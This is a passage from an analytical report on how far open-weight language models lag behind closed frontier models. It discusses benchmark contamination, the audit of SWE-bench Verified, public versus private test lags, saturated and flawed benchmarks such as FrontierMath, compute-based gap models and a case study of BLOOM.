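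AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's list of studies gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, compared with four months overall, while CAISI found a shorter lag on cyber tasks than overall. These estimates come from different tests and probably cover different models, so they don't establish whether open-weight models are generally better or worse at hacking than at other things.

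The closed frontier also made an unusual jump in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and placed Anthropic's Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's four-month lag is counted from February, before the jump. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the newer systems.

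### The estimates side by side

The lags below can't be averaged, because they use different rules for a match and cover different models.

| Source and date | Models | Tests | How the lag is calculated | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | ECI | Average over score levels, statistical ties count | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 onwards | Best Chinese against best American models | ECI | Average over days, scores within 1 point count as equal | 7 months (range 4–14) |
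| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, equally weighted | Task-level IRT, closest earlier model | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | ECI | Average over days, ahead in 5% of refitted versions | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same | ECI | Average over days, central score must be higher | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | Task-level IRT, closest earlier model | 6 months |
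| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | Separate IRT fit, closest earlier model | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Closest earlier model | 4–5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | Steps completed in the attack | About 7 months or more |

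## How much of the gap is hidden by leaked questions and training for the test?

Published lags disagree partly because evaluators use different tests, some of them public. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model scores higher than its ability warrants, so it looks closer to the frontier than it is, unless the frontier models were equally contaminated.

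### From copied questions to practice

In the simplest case, the training data contain a test question and its answer word for word, so the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. The data may also contain a paraphrase of the question and its solution, such as a translation or a maths problem with the names and numbers changed.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. A developer who expects customers to look at competition mathematics scores can train on thousands of other competition problems. The model does get better at such problems, but its score becomes a worse guide to its general mathematical ability. In the controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on arena prompts but did not improve its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

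A developer can also inflate a score without special training by testing many versions and releasing the one that scores best, as some did with private variants in the arena. Part of that version's advantage is luck, which new votes in the arena gradually remove. Rerunning the version on a fixed benchmark may not remove the luck, because some of it comes from which questions the test happens to contain.

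### What each check can detect

The most direct check for leaked questions is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. This works well for copies, but it misses paraphrases and translations, and it can flag harmless passages, such as a law that many documents quote. It also requires access to the training data, which frontier developers rarely publish.

Another approach is to write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and see how far the model's score drops. The new questions may be harder by accident, so the drop has to be compared with that of a model known not to have seen the original questions. If that model drops by 3 points and the suspect one by 10, leaks probably added about 7 points to the suspect's score. Small leaks are hard to detect this way because, with 500 questions in each test and scores around 80%, the margin of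 error on one model's drop is about 5 points. A parallel test also can't detect practice on similar tasks, since a model trained on arena prompts should do equally well on new ones.

Evaluators can instead use questions written after the model's training data ended. These can't have been in the training data, as long as the cut-off date covers every stage of training. But new exam questions often resemble old ones, and questions from 2025 that are new to a model trained in 2024 may be in the training data of one trained in 2026. Time lags are especially hard to measure this way because they require an older model's score on the same questions, and the developer may have withdrawn that model by the time someone has written them.

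Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still prompt the model to find out what it has memorized. OpenAI automated this in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it released in August 2024.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a real fault or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

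OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the correct fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the problem from the other model. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model produced, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

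These results show that the models had seen some of the problems or solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without recall, and recall may have helped it solve others outside the 31, so 6.2 points is only a rough indication of the effect's size. That is still large for this test, where the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If one model had that much help and another had none, the estimated lag between them could be off by about half a year.

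Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data wouldn't fully prevent contamination. The fixes are part of the projects' own code, so training a model on a recent version of Django still exposes it to them. Questioning the model can also miss contamination, since it may use memorized material that it can't reproduce on request.

The audit also found errors in the benchmark itself. OpenAI asked at least six engineers to review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most of the flawed tests either required a detail that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name, or checked for features that the problem description left out. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%.

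OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of probing found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too, and reports that frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### When contamination changes the gap

All three models that OpenAI interrogated were closed, so the audit doesn't show whether open-weight models are more contaminated. That is what matters for their distance from the frontier, because leaks that help both sides equally cancel out:

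> measured score gap = true gap + frontier's inflation − model's inflation

Suppose the frontier model's true score is 70 and the university model's is 60. If leaked questions add 5 points to both scores, the measured gap is still 10. If they add 5 points only to the university model's score, the measured gap shrinks to 5, and if they add 5 points only to the frontier model's, it grows to 15.

Leaked questions distort time lags more than score gaps, because a time lag compares a new model with an older one. Suppose a closed model trained before a benchmark came out scores 60 on it. A year later, the questions have spread across the internet and add 3 points to every new model's score. An open-weight model that would have scored 57 without the leak gets 60 and appears to have caught up with the older model, which had no such help, so the measured time lag is too short. The score gap between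 the new open-weight model and the newest closed one is still correct, because both gained 3 points. A public test can therefore make time lags look shorter than they are, even if open and closed developers are equally careful.

### Lags on public and private tests

A May 2026 study by the developers of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, compared how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the study set a threshold every 5 percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so, which produced about 110 crossings. By the date of the study, open-weight models were roughly 4–6 months behind on the public tests and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. Both lags had been shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025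 and had grown since.

The researchers conclude that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. They suspect that developers of open-weight models train for the tests, fail to filter all the test questions out of their training data, or both. An earlier analysis of results from WeirdML, a private benchmark, fits this pattern. On various benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds as OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months later. On WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview's advance after 11 months.

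The size of the difference between public and private tests depends on many judgements about which crossings to count. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the true first model to cross a threshold may be missing. The researchers rejected a crossing if a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. They counted a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the same two models crossed several thresholds. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements and gave reasons for each, which the researchers published. They overruled it in several cases, always to include a crossing it had rejected. Other people could reasonably decide differently, and with an average of six or seven crossings per benchmark, a few different decisions could affect the result.

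The study also counts crossings in a way that makes its lags longer than the time lag used so far. Suppose closed models reached 30%, 35% and 40% on a test ten, eight and five months ago, and a new open-weight model scores 40%. Its time lag is five months. But if no earlier open-weight model had reached 30%, the new one crosses all three thresholds at once, and the study records lags of ten, eight and five months, which average 7.7 months. The study's 8–10 months therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's four months.

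This way of counting applies to public and private tests alike, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. Several other things might.

The private benchmarks test different skills from the public ones. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category, which had the longest lags, are private. The public group includes older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If open-weight models are weaker at unfamiliar puzzles than at academic knowledge, the private lag would be longer even if no questions had leaked. The study acknowledges that it can't separate the two explanations.

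The scores also vary in quality. About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' own reports, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompts. According to the study's review of its sources, a single independent evaluator ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks. Three of these are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's task horizons). A comparison limited to these six would be more reliable, but it would have far fewer crossings and would still mix different skills.

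Some private questions may have leaked to closed developers. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Evaluators have to send the semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles to a developer's servers to test its closed model. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private questions is too long.

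Hosting can bias the private lag in the same direction. The best open-weight models are too large for most evaluators to run on their own machines, so they rent access from a hosting company. To protect private questions, they may choose a host that promises not to keep any data, instead of the model's developer. METR, Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) and WeirdML's developers all do this. But software errors or shortcuts at the host can make the model perform slightly worse than it should. Evaluators can compare several hosts, or check that the model reproduces a known score, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a small loss is still hard to detect.

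Leaks to closed developers and poor hosting would both exaggerate the lag measured on private tests, so contamination of public tests probably explains less than the full difference of about four months. The true lag could still be at least 8–10 months for some purposes. The researchers speculate that it is even longer on real work, because all developers train on tasks that resemble benchmarks, while closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

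### Why the gap grew in a new index

Artificial Analysis has responded to contamination by increasing the share of held-out tests in its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it announced that these tests made up 40% of version 4.2, double their share in version 4.1, and said this would make the results harder for laboratories to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It counts a test as held-out even if only the answers are secret, as with the physics benchmark CritPt.

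Version 5 followed on 28 October. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), reports that private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the weight. It also reports that Artificial Analysis found the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page also lists the score of 46.

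Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the new index came out, but had promised to publish them in full by 4 November. The best models that people could download on 28 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32 points, so the gap for models with released weights was 26 points that day.

IT之家 explains the change by saying that private questions squeezed out scores inflated by training for public tests. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* make this doubtful as a full explanation. Version 4.3 already included four tests with private questions or answers, which had 45% of the weight, so the share rose by only 15 percentage points. Version 5 gave 40% of the total weight to three new tests, and only one of them is private:

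| New test in version 5 | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | 15% | No |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam) | 10% | No |

Two tests that aren't private could account for as much as 7.5 points of the 12-point gap. On HLE-Diamond, Claude scored 68% and Kimi 37%. The test has a weight of 10%, so the 31-point difference contributes 3.1 index points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%, so Claude led Kimi by at most 29 points, which is worth up to 4.4 index points. Kimi narrowed the gap somewhat on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also isn't private, where it had the highest score of any model.

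This calculation explains the size of the gap in version 5, but explaining why the gap grew would also require both models' scores on the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped. Earlier revisions of the index still provide some evidence, because the same models have scores from before and after each revision.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 points and Kimi K2.6 at 54. In June, after switching to version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them 55 and 43. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12, yet the version history lists no new private test. The main changes were harder versions of existing tests and more weight on long tasks that use tools.

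The September revisions raised the private share from 20% to 45%. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had listed Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. On version 4.3, it listed Fable 5 at 50 and Sol at 47, and Kimi K3 scored 44 in September.

| Revision | Private share of the weight | Models | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June) | No private test added | GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 12 |
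| 4.1 to 4.3 (September) | 20% to 45% | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 (September) | 20% to 45% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4.3 to 5 (October) | 45% to 60% | Best model and best open-weight model, as reported | 3 | 12 |

Harder and longer tasks seem to have widened the gap more than secrecy did, although the evidence is weak. If secrecy were the main cause, the September revisions should have widened the gap most, but they widened it by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 6 points in June, when no private test was added. None of the revisions changed secrecy alone, and a point may not mean the same thing in each version, since all three models lost 10 points or more in September.

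Open-weight models don't always do badly on private tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. But Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the test's tasks as private but set in real open-source projects, so a model may have been trained on the surrounding code.

A cleaner experiment would give the same models public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. SWE-bench Pro comes close, since it draws tasks from both public and private code repositories. If open-weight models fell further behind on the private tasks than on the public ones, contamination would be a likely cause. Evaluators would still have to check that the two sets were equally hard, for example by giving both to programmers who had seen neither.

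### What published training data make possible

If a public model's training data is documented, as LLM-jp-4's is, anyone with access to the data can search it for the test questions and compare the model's results on the questions that appear there with its results on the rest. This check is impossible for most models near the frontier.

Suppose a university's model scores 50% on a test of 1,000 questions, and a search finds 100 of them in its training data. It answers 77% of those 100 correctly but only 47% of the other 900. The leaked questions may be easier, because well-known questions get copied more often. If a model that never saw them does 10 points better on those 100 than on the other 900, the leak explains about 20 points of the first model's 30-point difference. Since the leaked questions are a tenth of the test, its overall score is about 2 points too high.

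Researchers can also search for paraphrases, or train small models with and without the suspect documents to measure the effect directly. Synthetic data need extra care because a teacher model trained on the test may reproduce its questions in altered form, which a search for exact matches won't find. No search of the data can reveal how many versions of a model the developers tested before choosing one, so it helps if they report the number.

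Even a complete search covers only one of the two models. If the university's model is clean, the last term in the formula for the measured gap is zero, but the frontier model's inflation is still unknown. In that case, leaked questions may have made the university's model look further behind the frontier than it is, but not closer.

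## What happens when a test is too easy or too hard?

A test with no leaked questions can still give a misleading gap between models if it is much too easy or too hard for them. On a very easy test, every good model scores close to the maximum, and on a very hard one, nearly every model scores close to the minimum. Either way, two models get similar scores even if they differ a lot in ability.

### Near the maximum

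Under the logistic curve from item response theory, the same difference in ability changes a score less near the top of a test than in the middle. If all the questions are equally hard, a model whose ability matches their difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit more able scores 73%, a gap of 23 points. Models three and four units above that difficulty score 95% and 98%, a gap of only 3 points.

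Random error also shrinks near the maximum score, but not by as much as the gap between models. With 100 questions, the 23-point gap is about 3½ times its standard error, while the 3-point gap is only about 1.2 times. The test would need nearly 900 questions to make the smaller gap equally clear. When leading models score this close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated.

### Near the minimum

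On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. The standard correction assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer:

> corrected score = (score − 25%) / (100% − 25%)

On a test with four options per question, correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% into 20% and a score of 25% into zero. The correction assumes that a model guesses at random among all four options when it doesn't know the answer. This is often wrong, because a model may be able to rule out some options. If it always eliminates two wrong options and guesses between the others, it scores about 50%, which the correction turns into 33%, although the model didn't know a single answer. The correction also can't remove the luck in guessing. On 200 questions, a pure guesser's score usually falls between 19% and 31%, so scores of 27% and 30% provide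 almost no evidence about which model is better.

The table below shows an invented university model and a frontier model that is two units better, on tests where guessing doesn't help.

| Test | University's model | Frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, three units below the university model's ability | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Test halfway between the two models' abilities | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
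| New test, six units above the university model's ability | 0.2% | 2% | under 2 points |

The time lag also fails when a test is too hard. If a model scores zero, every earlier model did at least as well, so the formula just gives the time since the release of the oldest model in the comparison.

A test that Epoch AI announced in September 2026 is still too hard to measure the distance between models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test, which consists of 68 unsolved conjectures from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. A model that solves none of the 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, so the results don't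 rank those four models, and two solved problems are too few to establish that Astra is better. The paper also warns that the scores may understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The test is useful for finding out whether AI can solve important open problems.

### FrontierMath and its faulty questions

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's older FrontierMath test, rose from near the floor to the ceiling in 14 months. Professors and postdocs wrote its problems as short research projects. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Yang-Hui He (2026), who contributed to the tier, puts it at about 2% in *Calabi-Yau at 50* and recalls that people expected the tier to last for years.

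Luck affected the early records. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later record of 31% by GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% by GPT-5.4 Pro. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini alone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in a corrected version of the tier.

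Part of this rise came from repairs to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

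Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach. If no answer to the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems could earn credit, the maximum was 62%. The 48% result would then be much closer to the maximum than it looked, since the 23 solved problems would be about three-quarters of the sound ones. The true maximum may have been somewhat higher, because a model could sometimes match a faulty answer key.

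When errors in a test cap the achievable score, the cap can look like a limit on the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that this share would level off below 70% with repeated attempts. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems, so at least part of the apparent limit may have come from the test.

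The correction raised scores sharply without any change to the models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the original Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the later score at about 75%. The repairs can't quite explain the whole increase. GPT-5.5's 35% corresponds to 17 problems, and even if it solved all of those again plus all 12 corrected ones, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%. The rest probably came from luck or a different reasoning setting.

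If faulty questions never earn credit and are otherwise typical, they shrink every score gap by the same proportion:

> measured gap = (1 − share of faulty questions) × true gap

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are 13 points apart on the corrected tier. If 38% of the questions were faulty, the gap would be 8 points, or about four problems.

The faults affect time lags less, because they lower all the scores without necessarily changing their order. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings on the corrected set are similar to the old ones. But an analyst has to take all the scores from the same version of the test. Suppose a later model scores 70% on the corrected tier. In a table that still lists GPT-5.5 at 35%, the first model to reach 70% is Fable 5, from June 2026. With GPT-5.5's corrected score, the first model is GPT-5.5 or an earlier one, so the date is April at the latest.

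AI models have saturated Epoch AI's Tier 4 mathematics test but solved almost none of its Erdős test. Tests of intermediate difficulty are becoming hard to write. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises Greg Burnham's argument that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four properties: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform AI.

### Using the tests of each period

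One response is to measure the models of each period with the tests of that period, as Cloutier and colleagues did for their three eras. They argue that people design a benchmark to distinguish between the models of their day, developers improve their models until they saturate it, and people then lose interest in it. They therefore use tests such as school mathematics and single programming functions for 2022–2024, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam for the first reasoning models, and long tasks with software tools for today's agents.

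This keeps most scores away from the floor and ceiling, but it leaves no common scale across the years. In each period, Cloutier and colleagues set the best result on each test to 100, express the other scores relative to it and average them. By this measure, Llama 2 70B was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepSeek-R1 later began 12.1 points behind the first reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues present the second gap as smaller, but a point in one period doesn't represent the same amount of ability as a point in the other.

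Setting the best result to 100 also magnifies gaps on hard tests. A 5-point gap becomes 20 points after rescaling if the best model scores 25% and another scores 20%, but stays at about 5 if they score 95% and 90%. Much of the 20-point gap could be noise, but it would count about four times as much in the average as the smaller one.

Longer comparisons can use either a fixed index or a re-estimated one. A fixed index keeps the same tests, so an old score keeps its meaning, but strong models eventually reach the ceiling, and models much older than the tests score near the floor. A re-estimated index, such as the ECI, adds harder tests over time and refits every model's score. The ECI has no maximum, and in September 2026 Epoch AI could still separate Astra at 166 from Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

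The drawback of re-estimating an index is that old scores change, as o3's did between two editions of the ECI. A re-estimated index also still needs hard tests. If a model solved every task in the data, any sufficiently high ability estimate would fit its results, so the index could not measure how good it was. A fixed index is simpler for comparing a model with a frontier a year or two away, provided neither scores near the limits of the index. Over longer periods, it is better to take both scores from a single edition of a re-estimated index.

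### Measures with and without a maximum

The choice of measure also affects predictions about whether the gap will close. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that spends more on compute every year with a developer whose budget stays the same. The second developer also improves, because everyone benefits from cheaper chips and better training methods. Both start with effective compute C₀. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute multiplies by a every year and the frontier developer's by a larger number, b. On a measure P, the gap after t years is

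> gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

If the measure has a maximum, as a percentage score does, the gap always shrinks to zero eventually. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same highest value, though the frontier developer gets close to it sooner.

If the measure has no maximum, what happens to the gap depends on how fast the measure grows with compute. The threshold is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the base-10 logarithm from 23 to 26, but raises the logarithm of that number only from 1.36 to 1.41. If the measure's growth is regular enough, the gap vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than this double logarithm. The gap settles at a constant size if the measure grows at exactly that rate, and widens without end if it grows faster.

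Ability scores like the ECI rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, which grows much faster than the double logarithm. In this model, the gap in ability therefore widens forever, even though the gap on every percentage-scored benchmark in the index eventually closes.

When success rates are close to 100%, a small difference between them can mean a large difference in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a model makes an error on 2% of the steps in a task, and one error ruins the task. It will finish 34-step tasks about half the time. If its error rate falls to 1%, its success rate per step rises only from 98% to 99%, but it will finish tasks twice as long, 69 steps, about half the time. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a single point near the ceiling can represent a very large difference in compute.

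METR's task horizons illustrate the contrast. Both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer's horizon follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. The published constants give the figures below.

| March | Frontier's horizon | Fixed-budget developer's horizon | Frontier's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's success on one-hour tasks |
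|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 2035 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap in success rate grows from 22 points to 33, then shrinks to 1, while the gap in horizon keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts. In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of closed models grow faster.

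The time lag is the same on both measures, because both rank the models in the same order. In this example, the fixed-budget developer falls behind by another 0.45 years each year. By 2035 it is about 5.4 years behind the frontier, even though it scores only 1 point lower on one-hour tasks. The score gap can therefore shrink toward zero while the time lag grows, although on a saturated test random error would hide the lag.

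Which measure matters depends on what the user needs. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour gains little from a better agent once it succeeds on nearly 100% of one-hour tasks, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible task benefits from every increase in the horizon. Similarly, a cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so a stronger engine adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people, though engines can still improve against one another.

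### Does compute grow smoothly?

In the model, frontier compute grows by the same factor every year, but real training runs grow in jumps. Grok 3 used about seven times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had held the record for the previous 14 months. Fivefold growth a year would have produced a 6.5-fold increase over those 14 months, so this jump fits the average trend well. Too little is public about training runs since Grok 4 to test the trend further.

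Data centres show a similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have held the record at different times, so the trend reflects several developers rather than the steady growth of one.

Jumps like these don't affect the long-run result for measures with a maximum. That result requires only that both developers' compute keeps growing without limit and that more compute never makes performance worse. But jumps can greatly change the gap on a particular date, as Grok 3's release did.

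The fixed-budget developer is less certain to keep improving. Leading companies can keep their methods and data secret, which would slow convergence. If shared progress stopped, the gap might never close. Frontier spending may also grow more slowly if revenue doesn't keep up. Fogelson and colleagues prove that their classification of measures still holds if compute grows as a power of time, such as its square, instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer. With even slower growth, the result could change for measures without a maximum.

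Evaluators are also likely to replace a benchmark before the models' scores converge. Harder tests can then widen the gap again, as they did in the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. So a closing gap on one benchmark is weak evidence that the models will be equally good at the next set of tasks.

### Choosing a test

To measure a score gap, choose a test on which both the model and the best model of its date score well away from the floor and the ceiling. Where each score lies in the usable range is

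> position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from guessing, and the ceiling is the highest score possible given the faulty questions. It is reasonable to require both models to score between 20% and 80% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. At those limits the logistic curve is about two-thirds as steep as in the middle, whereas at 95% it is a fifth as steep. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 90%, both models should therefore score between 38% and 77%. HLE-Diamond is suitable for comparing Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, because neither scored near the floor or the ceiling.

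A time lag is easier to measure than a score gap, because it depends on when earlier models reached the new model's score. If a university's model scores 60% and today's frontier scores 98%, the score gap understates the difference in ability, but the lag can still be accurate. For that, the new model's score must lie in the usable range, and the older models must have taken the same test.

If two models are far apart in ability, no test with questions of uniform difficulty will suit both. Scores of 20% and 80% on such a test correspond to abilities about 2.8 units apart, so measuring a larger gap requires a test with a wide range of difficulty, or several overlapping tests linked by item response theory (IRT).

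## How far behind were BLOOM and Apertus by each yardstick?

BLOOM 176B came out in July 2022 and Apertus 70B in September 2025. Their developers published the details needed to calculate training compute, so the compute comparison is fairly reliable. The scores are harder to compare because few evaluators tested either model alongside the best closed models of its day.

### BLOOM's compute

According to its technical report, *BLOOM* (2022), the model has 176.2 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 366 billion tokens, about 25 billion of them repeats. The standard formula puts its training compute at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The reported electricity use of 433 megawatt-hours is roughly consistent with that estimate. It would run Nvidia A100s at their rated 400 watts for 1.08 million chip-hours, so the chips would have had to average 32% of their peak speed, which is normal for a large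 run.

The largest known training run in July 2022 was PaLM's, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so BLOOM's compute ratio was about 1/6.5. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that ratio puts BLOOM 14 months behind. The ratio is much more reliable than any for 2025 because Google had published PaLM's size and token count.

Measuring BLOOM's lag from the first model trained with at least as much compute gives a less stable answer. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 81% of BLOOM's compute. The first known language model to exceed BLOOM's compute seems to be Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021 with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, or about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That puts BLOOM nine months behind, or about 25 months if GPT-3 is counted as a match.

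*BLOOM* attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final training run and the rest to other work, such as intermediate training runs and evaluation. If emissions are proportional to compute, the whole project used about 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the final run's share at Google was closer to the 12% estimated for MiniMax, the PaLM project used more than 6.5 times the total resources of the BLOOM project.

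### BLOOM's scores in English

The best independent evidence comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which tested 30 models under standardised conditions. According to the BLOOM team's summary of the results, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 but behind newer models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Anthropic and Meta's OPT, so it ranked fifth of 30 at best.

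HELM's main findings include scores for the leading models and for the best of the rest. BLOOM is among the rest, so it scored no higher than the best of them. The last row below comes from the BLOOM report instead.

| English test | Best model tested | BLOOM | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | code-davinci-002, 52.1% | at most 16% | at least 36 points |
| Synthetic reasoning (artificial logic problems) | code-davinci-002, 72.7% | at most 29.4% | at least 43 points |
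| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | text-davinci-002, 62.0% | at most 36.2% | at least 26 points |
| HumanEval (short programs, one attempt each) | Codex-12B, 28.8% | 15.5% | 13 points |

Even these gaps may be too small, because HELM did not include PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, both of which it expected to be quite accurate. Adding PaLM's published scores would not solve this, since a test's format can affect scores more than the choice of model does. In HELM, OPT was tested on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. It scored 79.1% when given each option separately and 30.2% when given all the options together.

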